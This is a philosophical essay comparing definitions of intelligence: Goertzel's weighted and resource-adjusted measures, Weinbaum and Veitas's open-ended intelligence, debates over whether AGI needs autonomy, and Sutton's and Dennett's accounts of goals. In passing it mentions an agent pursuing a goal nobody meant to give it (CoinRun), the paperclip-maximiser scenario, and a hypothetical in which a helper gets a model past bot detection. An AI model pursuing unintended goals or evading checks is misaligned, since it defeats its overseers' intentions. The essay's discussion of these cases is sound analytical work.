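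Goertzel makes the goal a separate function, while Legg and Hutter's formula makes it part of the environment. The function converts the history of what has happened into a reward, so the same environment can be used with different goals, such as cleaning the floor of a flat or finding the car keys in it. His agent also receives its current goal as an input, whereas Legg and Hutter's has to work out from its rewards what its goal is. This is close to the three-part framework that Legg and Hutter had called more accurate and then set aside. But the agent still has no part in choosing its goal.

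The formula has no term for complexity, although the word "complex" appears twice in Goertzel's phrase. He explains that the weights gauge complexity, but the formula allows almost any weights, including Legg and Hutter's, which favour simple environments. With those weights, the measure would mostly reward achieving goals in simple environments. The phrase therefore describes the measure only if the weights favour complex goals and environments.

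### Who sets the weights?

Suppose a shop sells two household robots. Robot A scores 0.9 at cleaning and 0.2 at finding lost things, while Robot B scores 0.5 at both. For simplicity, there is only one environment and one time interval. One customer gives cleaning a weight of 0.8 and finding things a weight of 0.2, so A's total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and B's is 0.50. Another customer, who loses things more often, uses weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so A's total is 0.41 and B's is still 0.50. A has the higher total whenever cleaning has more than about 43% of the weight.

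Which robot is more intelligent therefore depends on the weights, and nothing in the formula favours one customer's weights over the other's. Goertzel made this explicit by defining an agent's intelligence only *relative to* a choice of ν and γ. Universal intelligence depends in a similar way on the choice of reference machine, but that dependence is easier to overlook.

Being open about the weights is useful in practice, because a care home can choose weights that match its residents' needs and get a useful ranking of robots. But this ranking measures how well the robots suit the care home. A hotel with other needs could rank the same robots differently without disagreeing about any fact, and the robots' intelligence presumably doesn't change when they move from one to the other.

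Goertzel also proposed a source for the weights, the Embodied Communication Prior. His blog post *Toward a General Theory of Feasible General Intelligence* (2011) describes it as measuring simplicity by how easily agents with bodies can communicate something within their community. The idea is that human intelligence evolved largely because people needed to deal with one another in a world they all saw and moved around in. That plausibly explains the particular strengths of human minds. The prior is less convincing as a standard for every kind of mind, because a solitary animal such as an octopus would presumably do badly by it.

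The labour market is another possible source of weights. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, discusses the view of Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Each task could be weighted by the wages paid for it, although unpaid work such as looking after one's own children would then get no weight. Goertzel judged that the language models of 2023 could come quite close to human capability by Nilsson's criterion if they were somewhat better grounded in reality and suitably equipped. Yet he considered the same models narrow, because they couldn't generalise far beyond the tasks people had already written about on the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, but his two judgements differed because he was applying different standards to the same models.

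In both proposals, the standard comes from outside the formula. In 2017, Goertzel and Monroe conceded that such a measure always "depends on who is defining the complexity measure". They suggested that much of intelligence may consist in finding the right way to describe the world and measure its complexity, and that optimising for a fixed measure is just mathematical crunching. If they are right, whoever chooses ν and γ has done much of the intelligent work before the agent starts.

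Goertzel defined a separate measure of an agent's breadth to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. It is the entropy of the agent's weighted performance, and it is highest when all contexts contribute equally. For two goals, the maximum is 1. The results for the two robots, assuming equal resources, are as follows.

| Weights (cleaning, finding) | A's total | B's total | A's breadth | B's breadth |
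|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

With the forgetful customer's weights, A is slightly broader than B, even though B is equally good at both tasks and A is hopeless at one of them. This is because A is good at the task with the smaller weight, which evens out the two contributions. So how robots compare in breadth depends on the customer.

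### Dividing by resources

Goertzel's second measure, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses. Q is the amount of resources, with memory, time and energy combined into one number, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount while pursuing the goal. The measure multiplies each term of the sum by η(Q)/Q and adds up the results for every possible Q. An agent that always uses twice the resources to achieve the same results gets half the score.

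If Robot A always uses 4 units and Robot B always uses 1, Robot A's total for the first customer falls from 0.76 to 0.19 while Robot B's stays at 0.50, so Robot B now scores higher. The enormous look-up table that imitates AIXI also stops being a problem, because it needs so much memory that its score would be practically zero.

However, dividing by the resources used rewards low use without limit. A program that scores only 0.01 on each goal but uses just 0.01 units would have an efficient score of 1.0, twice B's, although it is almost useless. A minimum level of performance would exclude it, but someone would have to choose the minimum. Q also can't be calculated until someone decides how many megabytes of memory count as much as a second of time. In 2021 Goertzel mentioned that one could instead treat time, memory and energy as separate objectives to balance against success. Then one agent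 would clearly beat another only if it were at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Many pairs of agents would have no ranking, which seems right to me for a fast, mediocre robot and a slow, excellent one.

### Do resource limits belong in a definition?

Some researchers include limited resources in the definition of intelligence itself. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". David Poole and his co-authors require an intelligent agent to make appropriate choices given "perceptual limitations and finite computation". Wang's definition also includes a condition about resources.

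Legg and Hutter called such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are unavoidable, every real agent has to cope with them, so the definition needn't mention them. If they aren't, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare.

The first half of this argument doesn't fit Legg and Hutter's own formula. Agent and environment take turns in it, so the agent can think for as long as it needs. An agent that takes a century over each chess move gets the same score as one that plays the same moves in a second each. Because the formula leaves out the limits that real agents face, AIXI can have the top score even though no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did point out that their measure rewards agents for learning quickly from past data,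 but an agent can learn from very few observations and still need a century to process each one.

The second half is stronger. It counts against Kurzweil's word "optimally", since a machine that cured every disease while wasting half its memory would surely be intelligent. It also counts against Goertzel's division, which would make Legg and Hutter's rat with human-level abilities many times more intelligent than a person.

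That objection doesn't apply to a fixed budget, however. An examiner who gives everyone three hours is making their results comparable, not claiming that faster candidates are proportionally cleverer or that someone who could think for a thousand years would be stupid. MC-AIXI's score in Legg and Veness's test also depended on how long it searched, so the score means little without the search time.

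For a researcher choosing between two algorithms, then, it is more useful to know how well each performs with a stated amount of computation than to know its performance alone or its performance divided by computation. It matters much less whether the amount of computation is included in the definition of "intelligence" or in the test report. Legg and Hutter wanted efficient algorithms as much as Goertzel did, and they disagree with him mostly about where to include it.

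### Goertzel's later view of goals

The 2010 paper includes a method for estimating both of Goertzel's measures by observing a real system. But a year later he wrote that his theoretical papers needed a lot of work before they would be directly useful, and not merely inspirational, for designing AGI. He had designed OpenCog, the AGI system he was building, from similar intuitions but not from the papers. In 2021 he still thought nobody had a theory that could guide AGI design the way aerodynamics guides aircraft design. So even Goertzel, who had the most reason to think well of the formulas, gives only weak evidence that they were fruitful.

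By then his view of goals had changed too. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) had objected that definitions like Goertzel's and Legg and Hutter's take goals as given. Two years later, Goertzel and Monroe agreed with them. They wrote that problem-solving and goal-achievement arguably capture only part of what is interesting about humans, dolphins and crows. On the open-ended view, they wrote, the crux of intelligence is changing oneself to understand the world in new ways, with new goals.

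In his 2021 review, Goertzel goes further and argues that no single number or list of numbers can measure intelligence in general. He treats skill at achieving goals as one of several measurable aspects of an intelligent system, alongside "joy", "growth" and "choice", which he defines by how patterns persist, arise and develop over time. He also argues against building real general intelligences to maximise a single utility function, partly because an advanced system will need to revise its own goals. Yet in the same review he uses reward maximisation as a framework for OpenCog's algorithms. In a later essay, *Open-Ended Motivations*, he explains that OpenCog can treat the reward function as part of its knowledge and refine it, whereas an ordinary learning system has it fixed in the code.

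Goertzel thus concedes most of the objection. He kept his formulas, but he no longer regards what they measure as the whole of intelligence. In the essay he lists "complex goals in complex environments" as his own definition, calls it similar to Hutter's, and says Weinbaum made a far better attempt than Hutter to capture the crux of general intelligence. He adds that an observer can often identify in hindsight which goals a self-transforming system was pursuing, but generally can't predict which goals it will pursue after it has changed. That would make γ impossible to specify in advance.

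He has more trouble doing without given goals himself. The essay proposes two for an open-ended system: to remain a distinct individual while growing into something it can't yet understand, and to help all other systems do the same. Goertzel accepts that the first goal contradicts itself and suggests handling it with a logic that tolerates contradictions. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) continues this approach with metagoals, which are goals about how a system's other goals may change. A designer still has to supply the metagoals. Goertzel could reply that they are so abstract that all the particular goals have to emerge as the system develops. But the same is true of Legg and Hutter's agent, whose one abstract goal is to maximise reward.

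In the essay, Goertzel also argues that no open-ended intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, as a machine in a well-known thought experiment does, because doing so would destroy its own individuality. He admits that such a machine may be possible, but he would classify it with atom bombs rather than general intelligences. Reclassifying the machine would not make it less dangerous, and a researcher who wanted to prevent it would still need to study how well it achieves its goal.

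In Goertzel's rough attempt to formalise open-ended intelligence, an observer decides what counts as a system and which later system continues an earlier one. Goertzel then measures the intelligence of the resulting chain of systems by the complexity of the environments it copes with and of its interactions with them. The observer may add further criteria for preferring some chains to others. Goertzel no longer needs a customer to weight the goals, but the measure depends on the observer's choices, so two observers could rank the same systems differently.

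## Weinbaum and Veitas's objection that goals are taken as given

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who worked at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, raised the objection that Goertzel came to accept. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, they argued that Legg and Hutter's definition, like Goertzel's, covers only part of intelligence because it starts with an agent that already has a goal. They thought the definition's assumptions were reasonable and close to common sense, and they offered their own concept as a complement to it.

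### What the definition takes for granted

Weinbaum and Veitas found four assumptions in the definition. The first is that the agent has a clear boundary, so everything is either part of it or outside it. The second is that the environment exists independently of the agent, which can discover the environment's rules but can't change them. The third is that the agent has a definite goal, which determines how good each state of affairs is. The fourth is that the agent already has general abilities, such as matching its actions to what it observes.

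All four hold for a robot vacuum cleaner, because its manufacturer arranged them. They hold less well for a human embryo, whose abilities are still forming, or for a market town that grew up around a crossroads without anyone deciding to found it. Weinbaum and Veitas objected that the definition leaves out the process by which things like these become agents with goals, and they thought this process might itself be intelligent.

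Weinbaum and Veitas overstated one part of their case when they wrote that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, because nobody can work out in advance how those agents will respond. An environment in Legg and Hutter's formula can respond to everything the agent has done so far. It could contain a poker player who gradually learns when the agent is bluffing, provided that a computer program could play the same way, and the agent needn't know the player's goals beforehand. The formula does leave out another kind of encounter they described, in which neither party has a settled goal until they have dealt with each other. For example, two strangers might chat on a train and end up founding a bakery together, and no tester could have specified the reward for that conversation in advance.

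Weinbaum and Veitas's main point is that defining a goal means defining a problem to be solved, so whoever gives an agent its goal has already posed the problem. They think general intelligence starts earlier, with forming or identifying the problem. For example, a nurse who notices that patients in one ward recover more slowly than the rest has found a problem that nobody set her. Rating her only on how well she solves it may miss the most intelligent thing she did, which was noticing it.

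### The universal goal

Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment, but Weinbaum and Veitas argued that an equally general goal, a "universal goal", would be absurd because any actions that served one part of it would harm another. For example, a vacuum cleaner with every possible goal for a floor would have to keep it both clean and dirty.

Universal intelligence evaluates an agent in one environment at a time, each with one source of reward, and adds up the results afterwards. The objection is sound against giving one agent all the goals at once, but it doesn't apply to this measure. An agent can be tested on conflicting goals without pursuing them together, just as a pupil can argue both sides of a motion in separate debates.

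Opposite goals don't cancel out in the total either. Suppose a machine has two buttons. In one environment, the left button earns 1 point and the right button loses 1, and in another the rewards are reversed. An agent that presses left for 100 rounds gets 100 points in one environment and −100 in the other, an average of 0. An agent that tries left once, and switches if it loses a point, gets 100 and 98, an average of 99. The learning agents in Legg and Veness's test also beat the random one despite the reversed rewards.

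The agent that switches does well only because its first press shows which goal applies. Without such a signal, it could do no better than the agent that always presses left. So Weinbaum and Veitas were right that something has to favour one goal over its opposite before an agent can act intelligently. They called this a "symmetry-breaking event". In universal intelligence, the reward breaks the symmetry. Averaging over goals still makes sense, but something else must first settle what the agent should pursue in each environment.

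### Finding problems in order to solve others

A goal-based definition can also cover some problem formation. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) imagine a language model with internet access, a human helper, and instructions to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. The helper does whatever the model asks, such as getting past a website's bot detection, but contributes no ideas. The model has to work out what it could sell, perhaps code fixes or small software tools, then compare the returns and expand whatever earns most.

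In doing this, the model sets itself one problem after another. Simpler machines already do something similar. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) describes how people can give an AI system an end goal and some constraints and let it work out how to reach the goal. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, names the destination and lets the car choose the turns.

Problems of this kind are instrumental goals, which a system pursues as means to something else. An agent that is bad at finding them will earn less money or arrive late, so this ability affects its measured success. But the agent's other abilities affect that measure too, so a researcher studying specifically how systems find problems would need a separate test.

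Weinbaum and Veitas are still right that instrumental goals leave the final goal unexplained. If we keep asking why the model does what it does, we soon reach the instruction to make money, which somebody gave it. With a person, the questions end in a motive like enjoying company or wanting to understand something, and reasoning about means and ends doesn't explain why they end there. Such reasoning also fits badly when pursuing a goal changes the goal. A man who takes up running to lose weight may come to care about his race times, and still care long after he has stopped weighing himself. By the standard of his original goal, the races are a distraction.

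That may not be a fault in a definition. A definition of height doesn't explain why children grow, and it would be worse if it did. Weinbaum and Veitas distinguished what it means to be intelligent from what it means to become intelligent, and considered the second question prior. An agent certainly has to become intelligent before it is intelligent, but research is more likely to take the questions in the reverse order, because anyone who studies how systems become intelligent has to recognise when one has.

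Weinbaum and Veitas gave no good reason to think that a definition of intelligence must include its origin. Some concepts do include one. For example, a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. But an exact copy of an adult, assembled this morning, would presumably solve the same problems as the original. Their objection is more convincing as advice about research, since people who define intelligence by success at given goals may never study where goals come from. The value of that advice depends on what their own concept of intelligence can offer.

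### Individuation and sense-making

Weinbaum and Veitas used "open-ended intelligence" to mean the process by which intelligent agents and their goals come into being. A year earlier, in *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014), they had tried to generalise human cognitive development into a model that would apply to other systems.

Weinbaum and Veitas took their central idea from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. It is individuation, the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. Simondon started with this process, whereas we ordinarily start with finished individuals and ask how one turns into another. He regarded an individual as a fairly stable phase of the process that may still change or fall apart. Weinbaum and Veitas used the term sense-making for individuation in cognition, through which a world of separate objects takes shape, along with the distinction between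 oneself and everything else.

Weinbaum and Veitas mentioned babies learning to talk only in passing, but the example helps to show what they meant. At first, a baby and her father share no signals and can make little sense of each other. When she babbles "ba", he happens to respond by rolling a ball to her. She says it again, and the exchange becomes a habit. He starts saying "ba" too when he picks up the ball. Some months later, she asks for the ball and protests if he brings a brick. She couldn't have had the goal of asking for the ball before the two of them had established, without planning to, what "ba" meant. Being able to ask then leads to new wants, such as hearing the same story again.

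Weinbaum and Veitas described two mechanisms by which individuals form. Parts of a system that already fit together interact more often, just as people in a multilingual group drift towards those who speak their language. The parts also restrict one another's behaviour until they are coordinated. Weinbaum and Veitas thought that most individuals have "fluid identities", which change gradually and may eventually become radically different.

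They explained values similarly, using the price of goods in a market. Buyers and sellers in different places at first agree on different prices, and the differences shrink as information spreads. This reasonably explains how a common price arises, but it is a poor example of how goals arise, because the buyers already wanted to pay little and the sellers to get a lot when they came to the market.

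Someone could say the same about the baby. She was born with hunger and, it seems, a liking for faces and voices, so perhaps evolution gave her the rewards and she learned to talk to get them. That explains why she wants milk and possibly the ball. To explain why she wants the ninth reading of the story, we would have to add an inborn reward for familiar stories, or a vaguer one for whatever interests her, and by then "reward" is little more than another name for what she has come to want. The example suggests that a list of given goals describes development badly, but it doesn't show that goals can arise where there were none.

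### The concept against Carnap's criteria

Open-ended intelligence is far from what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence". Weinbaum and Veitas held that natural evolution deserves to be called general intelligence "more than anything else", whereas Minsky had excluded evolution because of how people use the word. They also attributed a limited intelligence to galaxies, rivers and wars. Wang rejected definitions that would count every sorting program as intelligent, and a river is surely a worse candidate. Open-ended intelligence also doesn't necessarily peak in stable individuals, so a baby could presumably rate higher than an experienced surgeon with settled habits.

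The concept isn't simple, because to understand it readers need to master metastability, intensity, transduction and assemblages. These ideas come mostly from Simondon and Gilles Deleuze, another French philosopher.

Weinbaum and Veitas accepted that their concept of intelligence is also inexact, writing that it "can never be spoken of clearly". They gave the example of babies, who learn to talk although nothing they say at first is clear. But a linguist can record exactly which syllables a baby babbles and how often, so a process that starts out vague doesn't require a vague concept to describe it.

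Even Goertzel, a sympathetic reader, thinks that open-ended intelligence by its nature eludes formalisation. His rough summary of the concept has two parts, one of which is maintaining oneself as an individual, but Weinbaum and Veitas wrote that sense-making isn't necessarily biased towards preserving any identity. A researcher would have to choose between these two accounts before deciding whether a particular system was intelligent in this sense.

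Weinbaum and Veitas sketched a measure that combines integration and operational complexity. Integration is the sum of our uncertainties about a group's parts minus our uncertainty about the whole group. Operational complexity, as they described it, is the number of distinct ways in which the group can behave. They wanted a balance of the two, because parts that act independently don't form a system, and a system whose parts all do the same thing can behave in only a few ways.

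For example, suppose there are four lamps, and each is on half the time, at random. Our uncertainty about each lamp is 1 bit, so the sum for all four is 4 bits. If the lamps are independent, our uncertainty about the group is also 4 bits, and the integration is 4 − 4 = 0. If they form two pairs, and the lamps in each pair always match, our uncertainty about the group is 2 bits, and the integration is 4 − 2 = 2. If all four always match, our uncertainty about the group is 1 bit, and the integration is 4 − 1 = 3.

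To calculate operational complexity, we divide the group into two parts and work out how many bits of information each part carries about the other. We average this over all divisions of the same size and then add the averages for different sizes.

| The four lamps | Possible states of the group | Integration | Operational complexity by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 16 | 0 | 0 |
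| Two matching pairs | 4 | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four matching | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Weinbaum and Veitas wrote that a collection of unrelated parts has the highest operational complexity, but their formula gives it the lowest, because independent lamps carry no information about one another. The formula by itself happens to favour the matching pairs, which is roughly the balance they wanted from the two quantities together. They never specified how to combine the two.

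Someone also has to decide before the calculation that the parts are lamps, and not bulbs and switches, or whole rooms. Weinbaum and Veitas had first objected to assuming a clear boundary around each part. They said they treated the parts as given only for clarity, and they called the measure preliminary. They also said the goal-oriented approach was particularly successful at measurement.

### The research that followed

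A vague concept can still be useful if it leads to further research. Weinbaum and Veitas hoped in 2015 that somebody would build a simulation, but they warned that open-ended intelligence would be hard to use for any particular purpose because nobody can foresee what it will produce. Weinbaum pursued the philosophy in a doctoral thesis about how thought and the thinking subject arise. He published a book in 2022, according to Center Leo Apostel's seminar announcement *Open-Ended Intelligence in the Light of Gilbert Simondon's Philosophy of Individuation*.

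Veitas's doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019), went further towards a working system. Veitas built OfferNets, a simulated network in which software agents exchange things on behalf of people. Suppose Ann offers a guitar and wants a bicycle, Bo offers a bicycle and wants a lamp, and Cy offers a lamp and wants a guitar. The agents look for cycles like this one, in which everyone can get what they want. The simulation describes each item with a number between 0 and 1, and allows an exchange when the item offered is similar enough to the item wanted.

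Veitas explained the idea with a flea market, where buyers don't know exactly what they want until they see it, and may want something quite different after walking around for ten minutes. That is a good example of goals forming during an interaction, but his simulations only compared centralised and decentralised ways of searching the same network for matches. He wrote that the agents' "sole goal" is to announce preferences and find ways to satisfy them. He therefore gave the agents their goal in advance, as Legg and Hutter had.

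He also ran into a difficulty that Legg and Hutter had avoided. If every agent has its own idea of value, and that idea may change, it is hard to define value for the system as a whole or to measure its progress. He left the problem open. This is limited progress for a concept that aims to explain general intelligence, although the question may still be a good one even if no one has a method for answering it yet.

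### Must a system's goals be its own?

Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to know where goals come from. Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and argues that a system is truly intelligent only if its goals are its own. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021) reviews *Birth of Intelligence*, the book in which he makes this argument. Lee defines intelligence as a living thing's ability to replicate itself by solving complex problems in many different environments. He calls current AI systems surrogates of human intelligence because they solve problems that humans chose. A truly intelligent machine, in his view, would have to seek solutions for its own sake.

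Lee's definition is itself based on goals. Much like Legg and Hutter's, it refers to success in a variety of environments, but it fixes the goal as self-replication. It therefore has the same problem as Albus's view that the ultimate goal of animals is to propagate their genes. Mules can behave intelligently, for example by finding their way home, even though they are almost always sterile.

The review also describes the brain as an agent of the genes that sometimes pursues rewards that don't help them, as in addiction. On this view, a brain's goals also come from outside it. Lee needs to explain why an animal owns the goals that natural selection instilled in it if a machine doesn't own the goals that an engineer instilled in it.

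The enactive theory of cognition, which treats cognition as something an organism does to keep itself going, offers a better reason. Weinbaum and Veitas quoted three of its proponents, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hanneke De Jaegher, who describe a self-maintaining system as a precarious network of interdependent processes. A bacterium falls apart if it doesn't take in food, so food is good for it regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stops running but isn't harmed. The theory explains how things can matter to a system without a designer deciding that they should.

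Weinbaum and Veitas objected that the theory still puts one given value, the preservation of identity, ahead of all others. The theory also seems too narrow for people, who do crosswords and sometimes have goals they are ready to die for.

Ma and Narayanan take nearly the opposite view from Lee's. They see survival as just a long-lasting goal in a changeable world, so difficult that only an intelligent system can achieve it. They think a complex enough goal in a complex enough digital environment could require just as much intelligence. They consider the ability to create new goals a human trait rather than part of intelligence, and think that even an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent. But they also say that intelligence requires motivation, which they describe as the force that sets goals and measures progress. These claims are consistent only if an instruction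 can supply the motivation, as it does in their money-making example.

An enactivist could answer that survival differs from other goals, because an organism that stopped maintaining itself wouldn't be there to have any others. That seems right, and it may show that an organism's goals are its own in a way that a vacuum cleaner's aren't. But it doesn't show that the organism is more intelligent, just as choosing her own books doesn't make a translator more intelligent than one who takes whatever her clients send.

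### The 2026 dispute over autonomy

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature*, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that large language models already have general intelligence, so they had to take a position on this question. They conceded that the models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to trigger a task. But they wrote that "intelligence does not require autonomy", in a passage quoted in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They compared the models to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked.

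Will Conner, the commenter who quoted the passage, found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. He complained that Chen and colleagues barely addressed this. They added that we shouldn't conflate intelligence with autonomy just because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner's complaint is fair, because anyone who thinks that general intelligence requires autonomy will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent. However, Conner, who said that he was no expert, didn't argue for his requirement either.

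Chen and colleagues' definition makes their position harder to defend. They started from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and deciding what to work on looks like a cognitive task. They could reply that a model can do this when asked. If a doctor asks the oracle which unsolved problem in medicine most deserves attention, it may give an excellent answer. The oracle would then have the ability to find problems, which Weinbaum and Veitas thought goal-based definitions overlook, and would lack only the inclination to use it unasked.

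In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus count "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards for AGI. They write that current models fall short because they lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate their tasks. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an influential early one, but that definition doesn't require agents to choose their goals. When they first summarise what "AGI" originally meant, they mention flexibility, adaptability and transfer to new situations. They add autonomy only when they assess the models.

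"Autonomous" can mean either that a system pursues its goal without supervision or that it chooses the goal. A driverless taxi that kept forgetting its destination would fail by any goal-based definition, so it is legitimate to complain that a model lacks persistent goals. It is less clear why a model should lose credit because people formulate its tasks, when a passenger always tells the taxi where to go. (A trained system may also pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it, as happened in a video game called CoinRun.)

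Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports that Chen and colleagues don't think greater autonomy makes AI systems more intelligent, but do think it makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. An engineer deciding how closely to supervise a system needs to know how capable it is and how likely it is to pursue something nobody asked for. If a single score combined the two, an engineer who saw it rise couldn't tell which had increased.

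## Sutton's account of what it is to have a goal

Separating how capable a system is from what it is trying to do requires a way to tell whether it is trying to do anything. Weinbaum and Veitas described how goals might arise but offered no test for whether a system has one. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that studies learning from reward), proposed a test in *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), the note that pointed out the gap in McCarthy's sentence, and again in the paper *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2020).

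Sutton considered McCarthy's definition one of the best. He liked that it allows for degrees and varieties of intelligence, since a person, a thermostat, a chess program and a corporation all achieve goals to some extent and in some sense. He accepted that this would disappoint people who were looking for "true intelligence".

Sutton asked how we can tell whether a system really has a goal or only seems to. He answered that this depends on both the system and the observer. A system has a goal for an observer who can understand it more usefully in terms of its outcomes than in terms of its mechanisms. By "understand" he meant predict and control.

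The owner of a house, for example, can predict that the heating will come on if she leaves a window open in January, because she knows that her thermostat keeps the rooms at 20 degrees. She needn't know what is inside it. A repairman has to think about how the parts work, so Sutton concluded that the thermostat has no goal from the repairman's point of view. Similarly, a weak player can best predict a chess computer by assuming that its goal is to checkmate her. Its programmer may do better by remembering how the program works, especially if it doesn't look many moves ahead.

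Sutton took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as if it were a rational agent, and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. The physical stance is better for a falling stone, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

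### Does a goal depend on who is looking?

It sounds odd that the same thermostat can have a goal for one person and none for another at the same moment. McCarthy's definition makes this sound odder, because a system without goals can't have the ability to achieve them. If the repairman explained the wiring to the owner, the thermostat would become less intelligent from her point of view without changing. Minsky's view of intelligence as problem-solving that we don't yet understand had the same consequence, and Albus's objection to leaving out the problem-solving we do understand applies here too.

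Sutton can answer that something can depend on the observer and still be a matter of fact. Whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching, but it is a fact that a particular child can't reach it. Similarly, once we specify what an observer knows and wants to do, there is a fact about which kind of description helps her more.

That is a good answer to the general worry, but Sutton's treatment of the repairman still seems wrong. A thermostat that turns the heating on when the house is hot obeys the laws of physics as well as any other, so the repairman can't tell that it is faulty unless he knows what it is supposed to achieve. He needs to know both the outcome and the mechanism, so it doesn't help to make him choose between them.

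Observers are less likely to disagree about whether a complicated system has a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its policy network can play at a high level by choosing moves directly from the position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is a short description. Even engineers who have the list would do better to use the short description to predict who will win.

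*Folk-Psychological Explanations* proposes a test called the unity condition, which depends less on the observer. If a single mechanism accounts for a whole pattern of apparently purposeful behaviour, we shouldn't ascribe thoughts and wants to the system. If thousands of different mechanisms contribute to the pattern, we should, and there are many cases in between. A simple thermostat would presumably fail this test whether the owner or the repairman applied it. However, applying it requires looking inside the system, and people adopt goal-based definitions largely to avoid doing that.

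In *Mind Is About Information* (2001), Sutton discussed an older idea that doesn't require looking inside the system. The psychologist William James compared an air bubble with a frog, both rising through water until an upturned jar stops them. The bubble stays there, while the frog keeps trying things until it finds a way round. Sutton called varying the means to achieve fixed ends the essence of purpose. Researchers can test for this by putting obstacles in a system's way, and those who use the same obstacles should get the same result. A thermostat would do badly, because it has only one way to warm a house and will keep using it even when the front door is open. I think this is a better guide than Sutton's later test, although someone still has to guess the system's goal before choosing the obstacles.

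### What the definition left out of Sutton's research

Sutton's test makes usefulness part of the definition of a goal, but that doesn't make the definition useful for research. His own work suggests that the definition had little to do with his choice of methods.

Sutton (2001), in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, complained that researchers praised systems whose success came mainly from their designers' insight into a particular problem. He wrote that a better system isn't enough and that "it matters how the system was made". His practical reason was that a system that depends on manual tuning can't grow beyond what a few programmers can keep in their heads. He wanted systems that could check their own knowledge. For example, a robot that can tell whether it has managed to sit down can correct its own idea of what counts as a chair. This is useful advice, but McCarthy's sentence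 doesn't imply it, since a hand-tuned program may achieve its goal perfectly.

Chess is an even clearer case, because Sutton and McCarthy accepted the same definition of intelligence but drew opposite conclusions about programs that win by brute force. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that methods which can exploit ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human understanding of the problem. He gave the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion as an example. Neither man can have got his view of which programs to build from the definition they shared.

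### Making the idea exact

Dennett's idea has been more fruitful than that, because other researchers turned "more usefully understood" into something they could calculate. In Shane Legg's work with Hutter, the goal was part of the environment, but in *Agents and Devices* Legg and his colleagues asked how probable it is that a system has a goal at all.

Orseau and colleagues compare two descriptions of a system, one as a device that follows a rule for converting inputs into outputs, and the other as an agent that chooses whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer first gives the two descriptions equal probability, then calculates how likely each makes the observed behaviour, and uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities.

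They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices chose each move based on the previous move and what was in the cell ahead. The possible agents headed for one of the balloons. The researchers made the triangle follow several paths and got results that correspond to roughly these odds.

| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
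| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect path to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a triangle that merely reacted to walls is unlikely to have got there by accident. A system can therefore give clear evidence that it has a goal even if it is rather bad at achieving it.

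Whether the triangle counts as an agent or a device also depends on which descriptions the observer considers. On another path, the triangle first headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The observer would strongly favor the agent description if the possible agents included some that could switch goals, but would otherwise favor the device description. The triangle's movements were the same in both cases, so Orseau and colleagues had good reason to call their definition of agency relative.

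Whether something is best described as an agent or a device also depends on the observer's computing power. An observer with unlimited computation could describe any agent as a device by adding a program of fixed length that works out what the agent would do. Orseau and colleagues suggested taking computation time into account to reduce this problem. The dependence on computing power supports Sutton's view in one respect, because it makes goals useful mainly to observers who, like all of us, can't calculate everything.

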